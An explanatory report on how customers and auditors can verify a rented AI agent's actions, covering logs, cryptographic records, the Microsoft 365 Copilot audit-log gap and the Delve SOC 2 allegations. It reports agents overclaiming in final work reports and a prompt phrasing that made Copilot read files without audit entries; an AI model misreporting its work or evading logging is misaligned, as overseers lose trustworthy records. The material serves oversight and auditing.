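# Verifying what a third-party AI agent actually did without access to its runtime

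## What an outsider needs to know about an agent's actions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal by taking actions such as looking up an order, sending an email, changing a database or paying out money. Many organisations rent agents from another company instead of running their own. A rented agent runs on computers that the customer cannot inspect, so a customer or regulator who wants to know what the agent did has to rely on whatever evidence leaves those computers. Verifying a third-party agent means working out what that evidence can establish.

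*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign cyber agencies, describes an agentic system as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning software, and intended to run without continuous human intervention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses a stricter definition. It included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could change things on a computer as well as converse. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as refund an order. The harness is the program that carries out these requests and returns the results to the model.

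An agent's runtime consists of its harness, the servers the harness runs on, and the other software the agent runs on. Here the vendor, the company that operates the agent, controls the runtime and holds its records. The verifier is the customer, auditor or regulator who checks evidence about the agent from outside.

### What the vendor hands over

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a full activity log, which would hold the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent, with timestamps and identifiers for the user, session and model. This data is produced inside the runtime, so outside investigators get it only if the companies that build and deploy the agent share it, and some of those companies keep it for a limited period. The companies have good reason to be cautious, since the logs may contain personal and other sensitive information.

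In practice customers see much less. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 23 were fully closed-source. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. For many of the products sold to businesses, public documents left it unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs. An observer with no contract sees even less. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of what open sources can reveal about AI systems, rates cloud-hosted business agents as almost entirely opaque from outside.

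An agent's recipients, the people and services it acts on, see only part of the evidence of what it did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how that evidence is split between the affected service and the company hosting the language model. The service sees the action and the account or network address it came from, while the hosting company has logs that tie each model call to a paying account. Neither can connect these two sets of evidence on its own. Even the vendor may not see everything the agent does, because tools can operate outside the system's monitoring, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

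### Forty-one refunds

Suppose an online shop hires a vendor's agent to handle returns. In one day the agent issues 41 refunds. The vendor's log for that day shows 40, and nothing in it looks wrong. The shop has five questions:

1. Which agent, running which software, acted?
2. What did it do?
3. Has anyone altered the record since the vendor's system wrote it?
4. Does the record contain every refund?
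5. Did someone with the authority to do so approve each refund?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four layers of an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and permitted tools), the process running at a given moment, and the authority that a person or company has delegated to it. The vendor could replace the model or edit the instruction on when a refund is due, and the agent would still look the same to the shop. Knowing which software ran is also not enough to establish what the agent did, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

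An outsider needs to know the particulars of what the agent did, such as how much money it refunded, to which customer, and when. A configuration that permits refunds of up to £100 shows only what the agent could do. Log entries can also mislead. In some systems, each tool call first goes through a component that permits or refuses it and records the decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) identifies two ways that record can differ from what happened. If the component permits a refund but the record of the decision is lost, money moves and leaves no evidence. If the component records a permission but fails to deliver it, the log lists a refund that may never have happened.

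Integrity and completeness are easy to confuse. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made, and it is complete if every relevant action appears in it. The vendor's log of 40 refunds may have integrity even though it is missing a refund. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies a related pair of tests from financial auditing to agents: occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). To check occurrence, the shop looks for each of the 40 log entries in the payment processor's records. To check completeness, it looks for each of the processor's 41 refunds in the log, and only this second check reveals the missing refund.

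After finding the gap, the shop would still need to explain it. Zhao constructs a similar case, in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route the log did not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The same three explanations would be possible for the shop's gap.

Zhao distinguishes two kinds of evidence for authorisation, a confirmation and a grant. A confirmation, such as a click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window, shows that the interface logged a click under somebody's account. A grant is a permission from a separate server, and it counts as evidence for a particular refund if it names the customer and the amount. Neither shows what the approver understood. Attackers can also misuse genuine permissions. In a scenario from the Australian Signals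 Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the payments go out under a trusted identity.

### The agent's own account

The shop's first source will probably be the agent's closing message, such as "all of today's refunds are done". People rely on such messages. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes software developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, which becomes the main account of what changed.

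*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' final reports with their tool calls. Agents built on twelve models did five kinds of file-review task, each small enough to fit in the model's working context. Even though a file counted as covered once the agent had seen one distinctive line of it, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports from those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading. Most of these explicitly claimed a full review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. A refund is a more definite event than a read-through of a file, so these rates may not apply to refunds. But a confident closing message is still poor evidence of the work behind it, whatever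 the reason for the error.

Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports because they ran the agents themselves and held the transcripts, the stored records of each agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The shop, by contrast, gets its transcript from the vendor. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew rather than a sealed flight recorder, because the evidence comes from the party under suspicion.

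Reading a record carefully cannot replace checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made small alterations to 115 records and asked readers whether each copy was genuine. The AI model that best distinguished altered copies from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

### Hashes, signatures and tamper-evident logs

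Vendors can strengthen their records with cryptography, and four tools recur.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from data of any size. Changing one digit in a refund entry produces an entirely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second entry with the same hash as the first. If the shop kept last night's hash of the log, it can recompute the hash today to check whether the log has changed. But a hash doesn't show who wrote the log, when they wrote it, or whether its entries are true. A vendor that edits the log before the shop has received any hash can compute a new one to match the edited version.

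To sign data digitally, the signer uses a secret key and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes. Staufer and colleagues found that one of the 30 products they studied, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that a website can confirm where a request came from. A signed refund entry is hard for the vendor to disown later, but the signature doesn't show that the entry is true. Sokolov notes that it shows that a key held by the runtime produced the record, but not what software that runtime was.

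In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the entry for refund 17, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in the entry for refund 18, which reveals the change. Someone who controls the whole log can hide the change by recomputing every later entry, unless an outsider already holds a checkpoint, which is a later hash saved from the original chain, to compare.

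A transparency log is a public or shared log that only grows, built so that outsiders can detect later changes. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The log's operator hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single "root" hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs about 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports this proof size for a log of agent actions. A second type of proof shows that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one, with nothing removed or rewritten.

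Anyone with full control of the machine can still stop the software and rebuild the log, and a dishonest operator can show one version to the shop and another to the regulator. Outsiders catch this by saving root hashes and comparing them with one another. Zhang designed the system for agents on a user's own hardware and does not try to defend against an attacker with full control of the machine. A rented agent is harder to verify because the party being examined has that control.

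### Unaltered and still incomplete

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks the protection of agent records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. All four concern integrity, but Theodoro (2026) observes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that a log entry nobody wrote leaves no gap in a hash chain.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Omissions can also be accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, refused replies containing several tool calls and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

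Zhao proves that stronger cryptography on the same log cannot show whether the log omits actions. In the proof's example, the claim is that every refund that day had approval. In one version of the day, the agent issued 40 refunds, all approved. In another, it also issued a 41st without approval, and the log omits it. The vendor's log is identical in both cases, including its signatures and hashes, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the 41st refund happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The proof assumes that the vendor may omit actions but never invents them. If the vendor could also invent actions, the log would be even weaker evidence.

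One authenticated refund that is missing from a complete list of approvals is enough to contradict the claim that an agent issued no unapproved refunds. Supporting that claim is harder because it takes evidence, from a source the vendor does not control, that no unapproved refund escaped the records. Dai and colleagues tested such a source, a ledger kept outside the harness of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the ledger and the record in both directions exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

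When no outside record is complete, several incomplete ones can sometimes be combined to estimate how many actions the agent took. Suppose one log holds 80 actions, another holds 75, and 60 appear in both. The second log then contains three quarters of the first log's actions. If it also contains three quarters of all actions, there were about 100. The two logs together hold 95, so about five are missing from both. Theodoro tested a more elaborate version of this method on a system whose logging components were repeatedly killed and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, but Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs over integrity problems, and counting those as failures leaves the 90% target unproven. The method also needed a record of the final state of the affected systems. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the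 277 runs. The method fails without warning when some kinds of action are more likely to go unrecorded than others. At best, it estimates how many actions there were without identifying the missing ones, so the shop would learn that a refund is missing but not whose it is.

### Attestation and the other kinds of evidence

Three professions use the word "attestation" for different things. Auditors mean a professional opinion, such as the one in a SOC 2 assurance report, in which an independent auditor assesses a vendor's controls. Software engineers mean a signed statement about a program. A provenance attestation, for example, records how, where and from what source the program was built, often in formats from the SLSA and in-toto projects. Hardware specialists mean remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a report, or quote, identifying the software the machine loaded. The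 quote may come from a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator. A vendor with any one of these attestations could truthfully call its agent "attested", but none of them lists the agent's actions, such as the refunds it issued. Sokolov extends the word to signed records of an agent's actions.

Such a signed record of one action is more clearly called an action receipt. An ordinary vendor log is whatever account of the agent's activity the vendor stores and chooses to export. Recipients' records are kept by the other party to the transaction; for the shop, they are the payment processor's list of 41. In an outside investigation, people examine the vendor's systems and question its staff, usually after something has gone wrong. Legal rights of inspection produce no evidence themselves, but they can oblige a vendor to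 keep records and hand them over.

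## The gaps in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Most customers who want to know what a vendor's AI did start with the vendor's own log, and many have nothing else. In the well-documented case of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, that log omitted information it should have contained. When a user asks Copilot to find and summarise a file in the company's online storage, Microsoft runs the assistant, stores the file and writes the log. The customer therefore has no outside records, such as the payment processor's in the refund example, to compare with Microsoft's.

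### What the log should contain

Microsoft keeps a "unified audit log" for each customer, covering activity across its office services. Administrators search it through a web portal called Purview. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024), an independent specialist publication, explains that each record has two parts. The first part is the same for every service and identifies the record, the user and the time. The developers of each service decide what goes into the second part.

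According to Microsoft's documentation, the log should show who asked Copilot something, when, and in which application. A field called AccessedResources should list every file, email or other item that Copilot used to produce the answer. For each item, it gives the location, any confidentiality label, whether Copilot read or changed the item, and whether the attempt succeeded. Other fields identify the AI model and, if a custom agent took part, the agent and its version.

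The documented fields don't include the text of the conversation. For each message, the record holds an identifier, a marker for prompt or reply, and a flag for jailbreak attempts. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, explains that the text reaches Purview by a separate path and that an investigator needs a separate permission to read it.

When a person opens a file directly, SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service, logs a FileAccessed event under that person's name. If Copilot reads the file on the person's behalf, the log instead contains a CopilotInteraction record that lists the file. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, considers this correct because the person never opened the file. But the customer then has to rely on the list in the Copilot record, because if it omits the file, no FileAccessed event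 will show that Copilot read it.

### A summary with no file in the record

On 4 July 2025 Korman was using Copilot to generate log entries for testing a Pistachio product. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording that it had used the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he describes how he then reproduced this deliberately, just by changing how he asked for the summary. It worked even on files he had not previously used with Copilot.

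Published accounts differ on what remained in the log. Korman called it empty, and *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*, from the trade site Petri, reports that Copilot created no entry at all. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, describes an entry for the conversation that lacked the file's name. *AI assistant*, from the German technology news site heise, also describes an empty entry rather than a missing one. If the last two accounts are right, an investigator could see that an employee had used Copilot at a certain time, but not that Copilot had read a confidential file.

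The list of files seems to have depended on how Copilot presented its answer as well as on what it had read. The log was incomplete, but nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered a record after Microsoft's systems wrote it, although heise's headline called the logs "falsified".

### A fix without a notice

Korman immediately reported the problem to Microsoft's Security Response Center. On 7 July the centre marked his report as "reproducing", meaning its staff were trying to recreate the fault. When he went to add evidence on 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, but his report was still marked "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the following day.

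Korman then asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE number, the public identifier used to track a known security flaw. Microsoft declined, saying that it assigns CVE numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that it would apply this fix for them. After Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy, the company said that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which put it below the threshold. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers. Microsoft released the fix on 17 August, and Korman's article appeared two days later.

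Heise notes that Microsoft promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. That promise contradicts Microsoft's first reason but not its second. Korman concedes that the second reason is consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he objects to a blanket rule based on severity ratings. He argues that a flaw needs a CVE number whenever someone other than Microsoft has to assess the risk.

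He has a good case here. Although customers had nothing to install, they did need to reassess conclusions they had drawn from the log. A company that had cleared an employee after checking the log, for instance, would want to know that the log could have omitted files. Only Microsoft could tell every affected customer.

After publishing, Korman learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already disclosed the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The gap stayed open for about a year after that public warning.

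### How serious was it?

Copilot can open only files that the signed-in user is already allowed to open. The flaw therefore gave nobody new access, but it could hide what people did with the access they had. Korman gave the example of an employee who gathers documents before leaving to start a competitor. He also pointed to companies that rely on the log to meet the security requirements of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and to lawsuits that use audit logs as evidence.

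His broadest claim was that any organisation with Copilot licences probably had an incorrect log, since he had found the fault by chance. That is plausible, but he had no figure for how often it happened. He also could not show the conversation in which he first saw it, because Copilot had truncated his chat history. Microsoft's rating and fix confirm that the fault was real, but they do not show how many records it affected.

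Independent specialists agreed that the gap was a real failure. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wrote that it undermined the credibility of the audit system, and tested the fix by asking Copilot for a summary under the conditions that had caused the gap. This time the record listed the files, which is encouraging, but one request is not a thorough check. The same article reported a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows every file Copilot briefly consulted, the other side in a lawsuit may demand all of them.

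Dr. DSGVO, a German data-protection blog, was harsher, stressing that a simple user instruction had been enough to bypass a security mechanism. heise thought attackers had probably known the trick since Bargury's talk, which may be right, but it cited no instance of abuse. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, relies solely on Korman's article and names no organisation as a victim. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because the flaw removed the evidence that would normally identify them.

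### Why customers could not see the gap

A Copilot record that lists no files looks ordinary, because people often ask Copilot for things that need no file, such as a better wording for a sentence. The record also leaves out the text of the request, so without a file listed, a customer could not tell a request to reword a sentence from a request to summarise the payroll.

Customers were also used to gaps in the log that had innocent explanations. Microsoft did not start filling in the AccessedResources field for Copilot in meetings until March 2024, according to its notice *MC720180* (2024). The following month, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros found that the log contained no events for Copilot in Outlook and assumed that this was an oversight. An older Microsoft page listed Copilot use in Teams meetings without transcripts as unsupported by the log. Signatures or a hash chain would not have revealed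 the files missing from the log either.

Comparing the audit log with other records might have exposed some of the omissions. Microsoft also stores copies of Copilot conversations, including the replies, in users' mailboxes so that customers can search them for legal and compliance purposes. A reviewer could have looked for a reply that plainly summarised a company document and then checked whether the matching audit record listed one. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros examined some of these copies after the fix and found that they also listed the files consulted. Microsoft seemed to have changed the format, so earlier copies may have lacked that list. If they did, a reviewer would have had to work out from the reply which file Copilot had used.

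Customers can also retrieve conversations through a programming interface called aiInteractionHistory. This interface became more important when Microsoft blocked another way to access the mailbox copies, a change reported in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*.

Activity explorer, a Purview screen for reviewing how staff use AI, would have been less useful for this comparison. According to Microsoft's documentation, it takes its events from the audit log, so a file missing from the log could be missing there too. The mailbox copies are a better check because they hold the conversation itself, but Microsoft produces those as well. Comparing them with the log can catch a fault in one of Microsoft's systems. It is much less likely to catch a fault that affects both, or deliberate concealment by the vendor.

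Any such review also had to happen before the records expired. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the customer's licence. When Korman's article appeared on 19 August 2025, a customer on the default period could look back only to about 20 February, so its records from the time of Bargury's talk were already gone. By mid-February 2026, its last records from before the fix had also expired.

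The most direct check is to perform a known action and see whether it appears in the log. Korman found the fault this way by accident. The test can show that the log is unreliable now, but it cannot recover earlier actions that the log missed.

### A second fault, found by testing

Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog used the same approach on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for customers to build their own agents (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). In August 2025, they created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the records to arrive, then compared them with Microsoft's list of the actions it logs. Four kinds of event were missing: changes to how users sign in to the agent, changes to the logging of its conversations, sharing, and publication.

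Together these omissions could have hidden a serious leak. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation logging without either change appearing in the audit log. The anonymous conversations would also have been missing from the log, because Microsoft creates a CopilotInteraction record only for signed-in users. Datadog presented this as a possibility and did not report seeing an attacker do it.

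Microsoft rated this fault "important" too and had fixed it by 5 October 2025. Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing, but when it tested again in November, two were missing. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft reported that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog was still finding the two events unreliable when it published its account eight days later. A customer who tested the log only once, in October, would have concluded that it was working.

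### What the log covers now

Microsoft has widened the log since Korman's report. The log once excluded changes that administrators made to Copilot. Microsoft began recording when administrators publish, deploy, update or remove Copilot agents, along with changes to agents' settings, in late October 2025, according to a company notice (Microsoft, 2025). The table shows the state of the log in late 2026.

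| Activity | Coverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A signed-in user's conversation with Copilot, and the files it used | In the audit log | The customer must have auditing switched on; kept for 180 days by default |
| The text of prompts and replies | Outside the documented audit fields | Auditing is enough for Microsoft 365 Copilot; Security Copilot and some other products need a further policy |
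| Conversations with other companies' AI applications | Optional | The customer pays according to the number of records; kept for 180 days |
| Administrators' changes to agents | In the audit log | Datadog found two kinds of event unreliable in March 2026 |
| Anonymous users' conversations with a custom agent | No CopilotInteraction record | The agent's own conversation logging may capture them, if it is on |

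Customers can't assume that auditing is on. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) describes it as on by default for business customers, but Bertram quotes Microsoft guidance that excludes small-business licences, including Business Basic, Standard and Premium, from that default. Copilot activity isn't recorded while auditing is off, and switching auditing on later doesn't create the missing records.

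Microsoft also offers wider monitoring through Defender, its security product, though customers may need an additional licence. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists the agents Defender can observe, including custom agents, coding agents on employees' computers, and other companies' agents built with Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit. For someone renting an agent from another vendor, this monitoring therefore depends on whether the vendor built the agent with that kit.

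Many organisations set one retention rule for both Teams chats and Copilot conversations. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Revamps Purview Retention Policies for Copilot* explains that these older rules will stop applying to Copilot, so customers need new ones. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) describes the same separation. These rules govern the stored copies of the conversations, while the audit records expire separately. A customer that wants to compare the two has to keep both for long enough.

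Customers who are legally required to keep logs for longer than their licence provides can export the records before they expire. Microsoft plans to retire Search-UnifiedAuditLog, a command for retrieving records, in October 2027, according to *Microsoft to Retire Search-UnifiedAuditLog Cmdlet in 2027* (Redmond, 2026). Customers whose automated exports use that command will need to switch by then to a newer programming interface for querying the log, which is already available.

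## The Delve allegations and what a SOC 2 report proves

Few customers have the time or skill to test a vendor's logging as Datadog did. Many instead ask the vendor for an independent auditor's report, which for American software companies is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. A control is anything a company does to prevent or catch a problem, such as requiring a manager's approval for large refunds or closing a departing employee's accounts.

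A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on one company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the standards for SOC 2 examinations, and state laws require a licensed accountant to perform them. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, puts the report's level of assurance on a par with that of a financial audit. Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but Pawlicki rejects that term in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* because a certificate would imply that every vendor had met the same requirements.

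### How the examination works

The AICPA's trust services criteria cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An examination can cover any combination of them, though security is the usual minimum. Processing integrity matters most for the online shop with the refund agent, because it concerns whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with proper authorisation. A vendor can have a valid SOC 2 report that doesn't cover processing integrity.

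The vendor and the auditor each write parts of a SOC 2 report. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the article that made the allegations described below, explains who is responsible for each section.

| Section | Author | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor | The scope of the examination and the auditor's opinion |
| 2 | Vendor | A signed statement by management that the report is accurate |
| 3 | Vendor | A description of the system and its security measures |
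| 4 | Vendor and auditor | The vendor's list of controls, with the auditor's test of each control and the result |
| 5 | Vendor | Optional extra information, such as why a control failed |

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a rule that a manager must approve every refund above £100, the auditor would judge whether the vendor had put the rule in place and whether it would stop improper refunds if staff followed it. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The auditor would pick a sample of refunds above £100 from the period and look for the manager's approval of each one. If every approval is there, the auditor writes "no exceptions noted". If nobody asked for a refund that large during the period, the auditor writes that there was no opportunity to test the control.

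### What the report shows about one refund

A SOC 2 report contains almost no direct evidence about any single action by an agent. It describes tests and their results but doesn't list the vendor's transactions.

A random sample is likely to catch a control that fails often, but it can easily miss one that fails rarely. Suppose the agent issued 10,000 refunds during the period and the auditor sampled 25 at random. Each refund had a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. If 1,000 of the refunds lacked approval, the sample would miss all of them about 7% of the time. If 100 lacked approval, it would miss all of them about 78% of the time.

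The auditor also draws the sample from a list, which normally comes from the vendor. If the shop's 41st refund is missing from the vendor's log, an auditor who samples from that log cannot pick it. A careful auditor would first check the log against the payment processor's records.

A SOC 2 report can also exclude the refund because of its timing or scope. A report covering January to June contains no tests of what the agent did in August. If the vendor rents its computers or its AI model from other companies, those companies' controls may be covered in separate reports.

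The report is more useful as support for other evidence. If an auditor tested who could edit the vendor's logs and found that only two engineers could, the shop has more reason to believe that nobody altered the log of 40 refunds. The AICPA is piloting an assurance offering specifically for AI agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The Journal of Accountancy reports that they expect a full launch in early 2027.

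### The leaked reports

All of this assumes that the auditor carried out the tests. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that for hundreds of companies, no auditor had done any testing.

Delve is one of dozens of companies that sell software to help vendors gather evidence for a SOC 2 examination. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

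In late December 2025 an anonymous emailer told hundreds of Delve's clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public, and claimed that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed to clients that someone had made the spreadsheet public by mistake, but denied that anything was wrong with the reports. Someone at one of the client companies, using the pseudonym DeepDelver, then analysed the leaked files with help from people at other clients. The analysis appeared on 18 March 2026, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*.

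DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests, results and opinions in advance, and that audit firms signed them without properly examining any evidence. DeepDelver searched the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for a sentence about software that scans employees' computers and found it in 493. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

The figure of 493 counts reports that shared particular sentences in Section 3, which the vendor is supposed to write, though many accounts cite it as a count of nearly identical reports. The 259 Type II reports in the leak are stronger evidence because their repeated text was in Section 4, among the auditor's own results.

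According to DeepDelver, all 259 reports recorded that the auditor had been unable to test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. The reports recorded no security incidents, significant changes in key staff, "cyber incidents" or lost customers at any of the companies. The explanation about security incidents was missing the same word each time ("because there no security incidents reported"). The explanation about cyber incidents was given for a control requiring cyber insurance, which an auditor can test by asking to see the policy, even if no incident has occurred.

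A quiet few months would be normal for one small company, but it is hard to believe that all 259 had them. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during its period, the chance that all 259 did would be only about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be less than one in a billion, and that accounts for only one of the four coincidences.

DeepDelver found other signs that software had generated the reports:

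- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, although the client had not yet supplied a description of its company.
- Rows in the spreadsheet filled with random letters, apparently as a trial, had produced reports containing the same letters.
- One report had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.
- The standard text recorded that the auditor had inspected agreements from a sample of new contractors. DeepDelver's company had no contractors.

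DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made minutes for board meetings, and admits that DeepDelver's own company adopted minutes for a meeting that never took place. The admission is more believable because it is against DeepDelver's interest. But DeepDelver is anonymous, so outsiders can't question them, and the article's claims about Delve's sales calls and private promises rest mainly on their word. The analysis of the reports is easier to check, because DeepDelver published links to the files.

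### Delve's answer

Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company does not issue SOC 2 reports. It collects evidence, shows it to auditors and provides a draft report for customers to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network.

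Delve says overlap between reports is normal because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It also says that its templates came from auditors and that the board minutes were starting points for customers to correct.

Shared templates could explain much of the repetition in Section 3 and in the list of controls, but they don't explain identical test results well. An auditor may start with standard wording but has to change it for a company that has lost a customer or replaced its head of security. If auditors also supplied the wording of the results, they would bear more of the blame, but the results would be no more reliable.

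The leaked files were drafts, so auditors could in principle have corrected them before signing. DeepDelver anticipated this defence and compared drafts with the final reports that companies had released. For the two companies the article gives as examples, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature.

By early April Delve's tone had changed. Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, had halted any automation that interacted with audit work, and offered customers free repeat audits. Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal its data. If true, that matters for the writer's motives and legal position, but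 it does not explain why 259 reports contained the same test results.

### What has happened since

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory of companies, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. Several customers also left, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among those moving to rival platforms. Another customer, LiteLLM, announced that it would get a new certification through a competitor and find its own independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*.

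The reports of lawsuits are less clear. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but does not name the court or the parties. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes five lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers and which the article links to Delve. The class action it discusses, Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation, accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. Mercor allegedly relied on Delve's work, but the case would not by itself establish whether Delve's reports were false.

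According to Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, supervision is split between state boards, which license individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which becomes involved when a matter affects public companies. Oliver finds it unclear who is checking when private companies use SOC 2 reports to win business. Neither Oliver nor later coverage in the Journal of Accountancy reports any regulatory action against Delve. In May 2026, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* still described the allegations as unproven.

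The accounting profession had been warned about the general problem and has acted on it. In February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's article, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted an experienced auditor as saying of some high-volume firms' reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

Accounting firms that do this work must undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their engagements. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert that the AICPA sent to these reviewers in May 2026. The AICPA warned that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal copied work. If a reviewer sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, the AICPA suggests comparing about five reports from different partners at the firm.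 If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer would probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. The firm might then have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review.

This response is sensible because it gives somebody the job of comparing several of a firm's reports, but it works only on firms that take part in peer review. Pawlicki notes that accountants who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled in peer review, and people who sign without a licence, are breaking state law, but somebody other than the peer reviewers has to catch them.

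### Who pays the auditor

The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as a company does for a financial audit. ComplianceHub points out that the customers who rely on the report bear much of the risk if it is wrong. A vendor that only needs a document to close a sale therefore has a reason to pick a fast, cheap and undemanding auditor.

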